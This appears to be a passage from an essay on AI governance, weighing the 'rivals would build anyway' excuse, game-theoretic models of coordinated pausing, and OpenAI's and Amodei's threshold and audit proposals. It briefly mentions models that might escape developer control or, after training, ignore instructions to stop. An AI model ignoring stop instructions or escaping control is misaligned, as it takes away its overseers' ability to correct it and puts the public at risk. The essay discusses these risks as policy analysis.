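The case for proceeding is strongest when the developer really would lower the total risk. In the version of the earlier example where only the first system matters, the public faces a 3.5% risk if the careful developer proceeds and a 4.5% risk if it stops. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that one percentage point represents 80 million expected deaths. A developer that stops could say that it did not cause any catastrophe that followed, and its staff might feel less troubled, but the people who would bear the extra risk have little reason to be grateful for its decision.

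Glover objected strongly to refusals of this kind. He criticised Alexander Solzhenitsyn's resolve that lies may come to rule the world, but not through him, because it puts a person's own purity ahead of what happens to everyone else. Williams answered this charge in a later essay, *Utilitarianism and Moral Self-Indulgence*, arguing that a refusal is self-indulgent only if the person is thinking about himself, and not if he refuses for the sake of the people he would hurt. This defends George, but it is less useful to a developer in this example, because the people the developer would be trying to protect by refusing are safer if it proceeds.

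One reply is that those people never agreed to the risk. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient without permission if the operation makes the patient safer, because the patient can't be asked. But a developer can ask the public, through legislatures. OpenAI's leaders wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that people around the world should "democratically decide on the bounds and defaults" for AI, though they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. A developer that presumes consent in the meantime also profits from that presumption.

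However, the lack of consent does not establish that the developer should stop. The public has not agreed to the rivals' 5% either, and nobody asks its permission when the careful developer withdraws. The objection does show that the decision belongs to someone other than the developer.

The other reply is that almost every developer can use the same excuse. Suppose A's models carry a 2% risk, B's 5% and C's 8%. A continues because B would otherwise take its place, and B continues because of C. C cannot point to a riskier developer, so it says that the others will build anyway. All three might agree that it would be best if everyone stopped. But each predicts that the other two will continue, and the prediction is true partly because they accept the same argument. Developers who use the excuse therefore help to make it true that others will build. A developer can also try to change its rivals'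 plans.

### What a developer still owes if it proceeds

Even a good excuse holds only while its premises are true. A developer that sincerely says it would stop if not for its rivals has reason to want that situation to end and to avoid making it worse, and several duties follow from this.

The developer should say publicly that the risk is too high. Mentioning "serious risks" is not enough, because people use the same words about risks they find acceptable. The developer in the opening example would have to publish its 2% estimate alongside its 1% limit and say that it is going ahead because of its competitors. Repeating Amodei's view that the right choices can make the risks very small would not be enough either, because a company in a shortfall has to say how large the risks are given the choices it has actually made.

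The developer should seek binding rules, including rules that could stop its own next model. Amodei has done some of this. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) describes his call in June for mandatory tests for the dangers of cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. But Dave Karpf, a critic of the industry, objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei has asked only for regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, such as making rivals adopt tests that Anthropic already runs. A company can best answer that charge by backing a rule that would burden it more than it would burden others.

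The developer should also stop if the others will, and should say in advance which developers must take part, which activities they must halt and what evidence would satisfy each side. Without those details, a company can always say its condition has not been met. OpenAI made an unusual promise of this type in its 2018 charter. If a safety-conscious project with good values came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. The charter suggested one possible trigger, a better-than-even chance of success within two years, but left OpenAI to judge whether a rival's values were good enough.

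Finally, the developer should go no faster than its excuse requires. If it has to keep up with careless rivals to influence them, that doesn't justify being a year ahead of them.

### When a promise to pause is enough

Whether promises can solve the problem depends on what each developer would gain by breaking them. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose to pause or proceed without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is how good the outcome is for A, and the second is how good it is for B.

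| | B pauses | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A proceeds | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let p be the probability that B pauses. Pausing is worth 3p to A, and proceeding is worth 2p + 1 × (1 − p), or 1 + p. Pausing is better when 3p > 1 + p, or when p is above 50%. Both developers therefore pause and get 3 if each thinks the other will probably pause, but they both proceed and get 1 if each thinks the other will probably proceed, although neither wanted that result.

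In this game, it is enough for each developer to promise to pause if the other does. Each does better by pausing when the other pauses, so once they believe each other, neither has a reason to cheat. That trust is harder to establish among more companies. If a pause is worth 3 when all four rivals join it and nothing otherwise, each rival has to be about 84% likely to pause for the chance that all four do to reach 50%.

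Now suppose a developer that proceeds while its rival pauses gets 4 instead of 2. Proceeding is worth 4p + 1 × (1 − p), or 1 + 3p, which is always 1 more than pausing. Both developers will proceed whatever they expect of each other, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 3 by pausing together. If A offers to pause provided B does too, B's best response is to agree and then proceed.

An enforced penalty F on anyone who proceeds changes the result, making pausing better whenever F is greater than 1. If inspectors catch only half of those who proceed, F has to exceed 2.

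Repeating the game can have a similar effect without a regulator. A developer that cheats gains 1 in the first round, but if its rival then never pauses again, it loses 2 in every later round. Each developer therefore gains nothing overall by cheating if it values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. This deterrent fails if the cheating stays hidden or if one round of racing is enough to win permanently.

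It is hard to know which game frontier developers are playing. A company that thinks its next model might escape its control should not put a high value on building it alone. But Karpf notes that Anthropic was preparing to tell investors about a potential market of $30 trillion, and a prize that large makes the payoff of 4 for building alone more believable. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic and OpenAI have both acknowledged that slowing down hurts them competitively. That fits both games, since a developer that pauses alone gets nothing in either.

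Many people at frontier developers want to be able to slow down together. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter on slowing the field, has 1,386 signatures from employees of these companies. They write that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and that the world lacks the tools to set the pace deliberately. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. In September, ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Amodei and Altman agreed on the need to slow down, but that putting this into practice was harder. Such statements could be enough to start a pause in the first game, but would change nothing in the second.

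### Coordinated pausing

In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, set out a scheme for stopping together:

1. Someone tests each frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on that model and on similar ones.
3. The other developers learn of the result and pause their own similar work.
4. During the pause, the developer contains the model, investigates the failure and adds safety precautions.
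5. Work resumes only when the precautions reach a set safety threshold.

A pause would cover training and release. Developers would also restrict access to similar models already in service and stop publishing related research. The fifth step is an adequacy standard that applies to everyone at once. If known mitigations fell short of it, the pause would last until someone found a better one, and no participant would fall behind another by waiting.

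Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to run the scheme.

| Version | Who checks | What a developer risks by not pausing |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Whistleblowers and the public | Criticism |
| Agreement among developers | The other developers | Contractual penalties |
| One auditor for all | The auditor | Damages for breach of contract |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | Fines |

Only the voluntary version depends entirely on expectations, and they consider it the worst. They find the shared auditor especially promising because it might be both useful and achievable, and they think the law should eventually require developers to pause. The second game shows a weakness in the two middle versions. A developer can often break a contract and just pay the penalty, so the penalty has to be worth more than the lead the developer would gain.

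Alaga and Schuett do not say how dangerous a capability must be to trigger a pause, or how similar another company's model must be for the pause to apply to it. Companies could also abuse the scheme. A leading company might fail a test on purpose to hold its rivals back, and a company that is behind might welcome a pause as a chance to catch up. If developers kept improving their methods on smaller models during the pause, capabilities could jump when it ended.

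Competition law is another obstacle. European law prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and American law prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade. Alaga and Schuett warn that American courts may not accept a public benefit as a defence. They suggest that developers make separate commitments without discussing them, and that an auditor relay the warnings. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support.

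Frontier developers could have tried something like this in August 2026, when OpenAI concluded that Astra might have Critical cyber capability. Under the scheme, OpenAI's competitors would have paused work on similar models. Anthropic did pause some training that summer, but because of its own incidents, and no auditor or agreement connected the two pauses.

### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's essay of 30 November 2026 proposes requiring sufficient safeguards before each new capability threshold and limiting how capable superintelligence may become compared with people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve.

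Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes OpenAI's leaders as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control of its future. They call this a commitment that every frontier developer should be willing to make. As OpenAI's own commitment, it makes no exception if competitors build superintelligence. But Constantin also reports that the leaders want shared rules so that cautious developers are not left behind, and that OpenAI's September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

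They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A common measure would help, because developers cannot keep to a shared limit if each calculates it differently. However, perplexity does not measure danger. Two models could predict text equally well while only one, after further training, breaks into computers or ignores instructions to stop. OpenAI partly allows for this by saying the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

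OpenAI leaves the first limit open and does not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that did not comply. The Canadian commentator Stephen Downes called OpenAI's essay a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since a requirement to prove safeguards first would be a real limit if someone applied it. But without a checker or a penalty, the proposal is a conditional promise that works only if no company would gain by breaking it.

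In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September, OpenAI called for a mechanism to make national and international standards compatible, with common measurements and incident-reporting protocols, and said that the United States should lead. Common measurements could raise each developer's confidence that the others are complying, but they would still need to be backed by a penalty if developers could gain by cheating.

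### Amodei's five principles

On the same day, Amodei proposed a law based on five principles, which go much further on enforcement:

- Developers would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test and audit the models.
- Evaluators with the kind of access employees have would work inside each company.
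- Developers would wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
- An agency would stop a model above a capability threshold if its safety and security had not kept up.

In *AI*, a newsletter post about the essay, Parekh (2026) highlights the power to block training runs inside a company as well as releases. Parekh thinks the second and fifth principles together come close to requiring a licence to train, and considers this the essay's most far-reaching idea. In the second game, this power is stronger than a fine, because a developer that cannot train the model gets no prize for proceeding. It would also apply to companies that never promised anything.

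Amodei had also considered slowing the field by capping the computing power that companies may use for capability research. He now prefers thresholds because they reward developers for making models safer. A cap would slow careful and careless companies alike. But officials could check a cap by counting chips, whereas a threshold requires them to judge whether safeguards are good enough. That judgement is the adequacy standard, and the outline as Parekh describes it gives no value for L.

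In passages of the essay that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei also says that complying with the new law should not protect companies from lawsuits, and that they should pay for harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but is not enough alone. Because a rule of reasonable care has the gap that Shavell identified, only the agency in Amodei's plan could stop a developer that had taken every reasonable measure but was still in a shortfall.

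Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed. Parekh expects the Democrats, who will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, to try to pass a bill, which would need President Trump's signature. A federal law could end the contest between American developers, but it would not bind a developer in China. One signatory of the July letter wrote that such measures work only if countries adopt them internationally, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

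### Who should set the pace

Karpf rejects the first step of the excuse, writing that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable". In his view, regulation shapes what companies find profitable, so governments can change what gets built. Responding to Amodei's September essay, he accepts that Amodei is sincere, but observes that Amodei's company was winning the race and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

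Karpf's main example is the plan to put outside evaluators inside the companies. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Anthropic advertises junior posts at around $400,000 a year. Karpf argues that evaluators who do similar work for a fifth of that pay will eventually apply for jobs at the company, and that if the industry pays them as well as its own staff, they will depend on it. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop fraud at its client Enron. He also cites the writer SE Gyges, who says that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it.

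The November proposals address part of this, because a public agency could block a model regardless of the company's view. They do not address Karpf's complaint that it is a mistake to let an industry shape its own regulation. Legislatures should consult companies, which know the most about their models. But a developer that proceeds in a shortfall has a direct interest in where the threshold is set, because a threshold just above its next model would let it continue. If the developer sincerely believes what it says about its rivals, it should be willing to supply the evidence and let someone else set the threshold.
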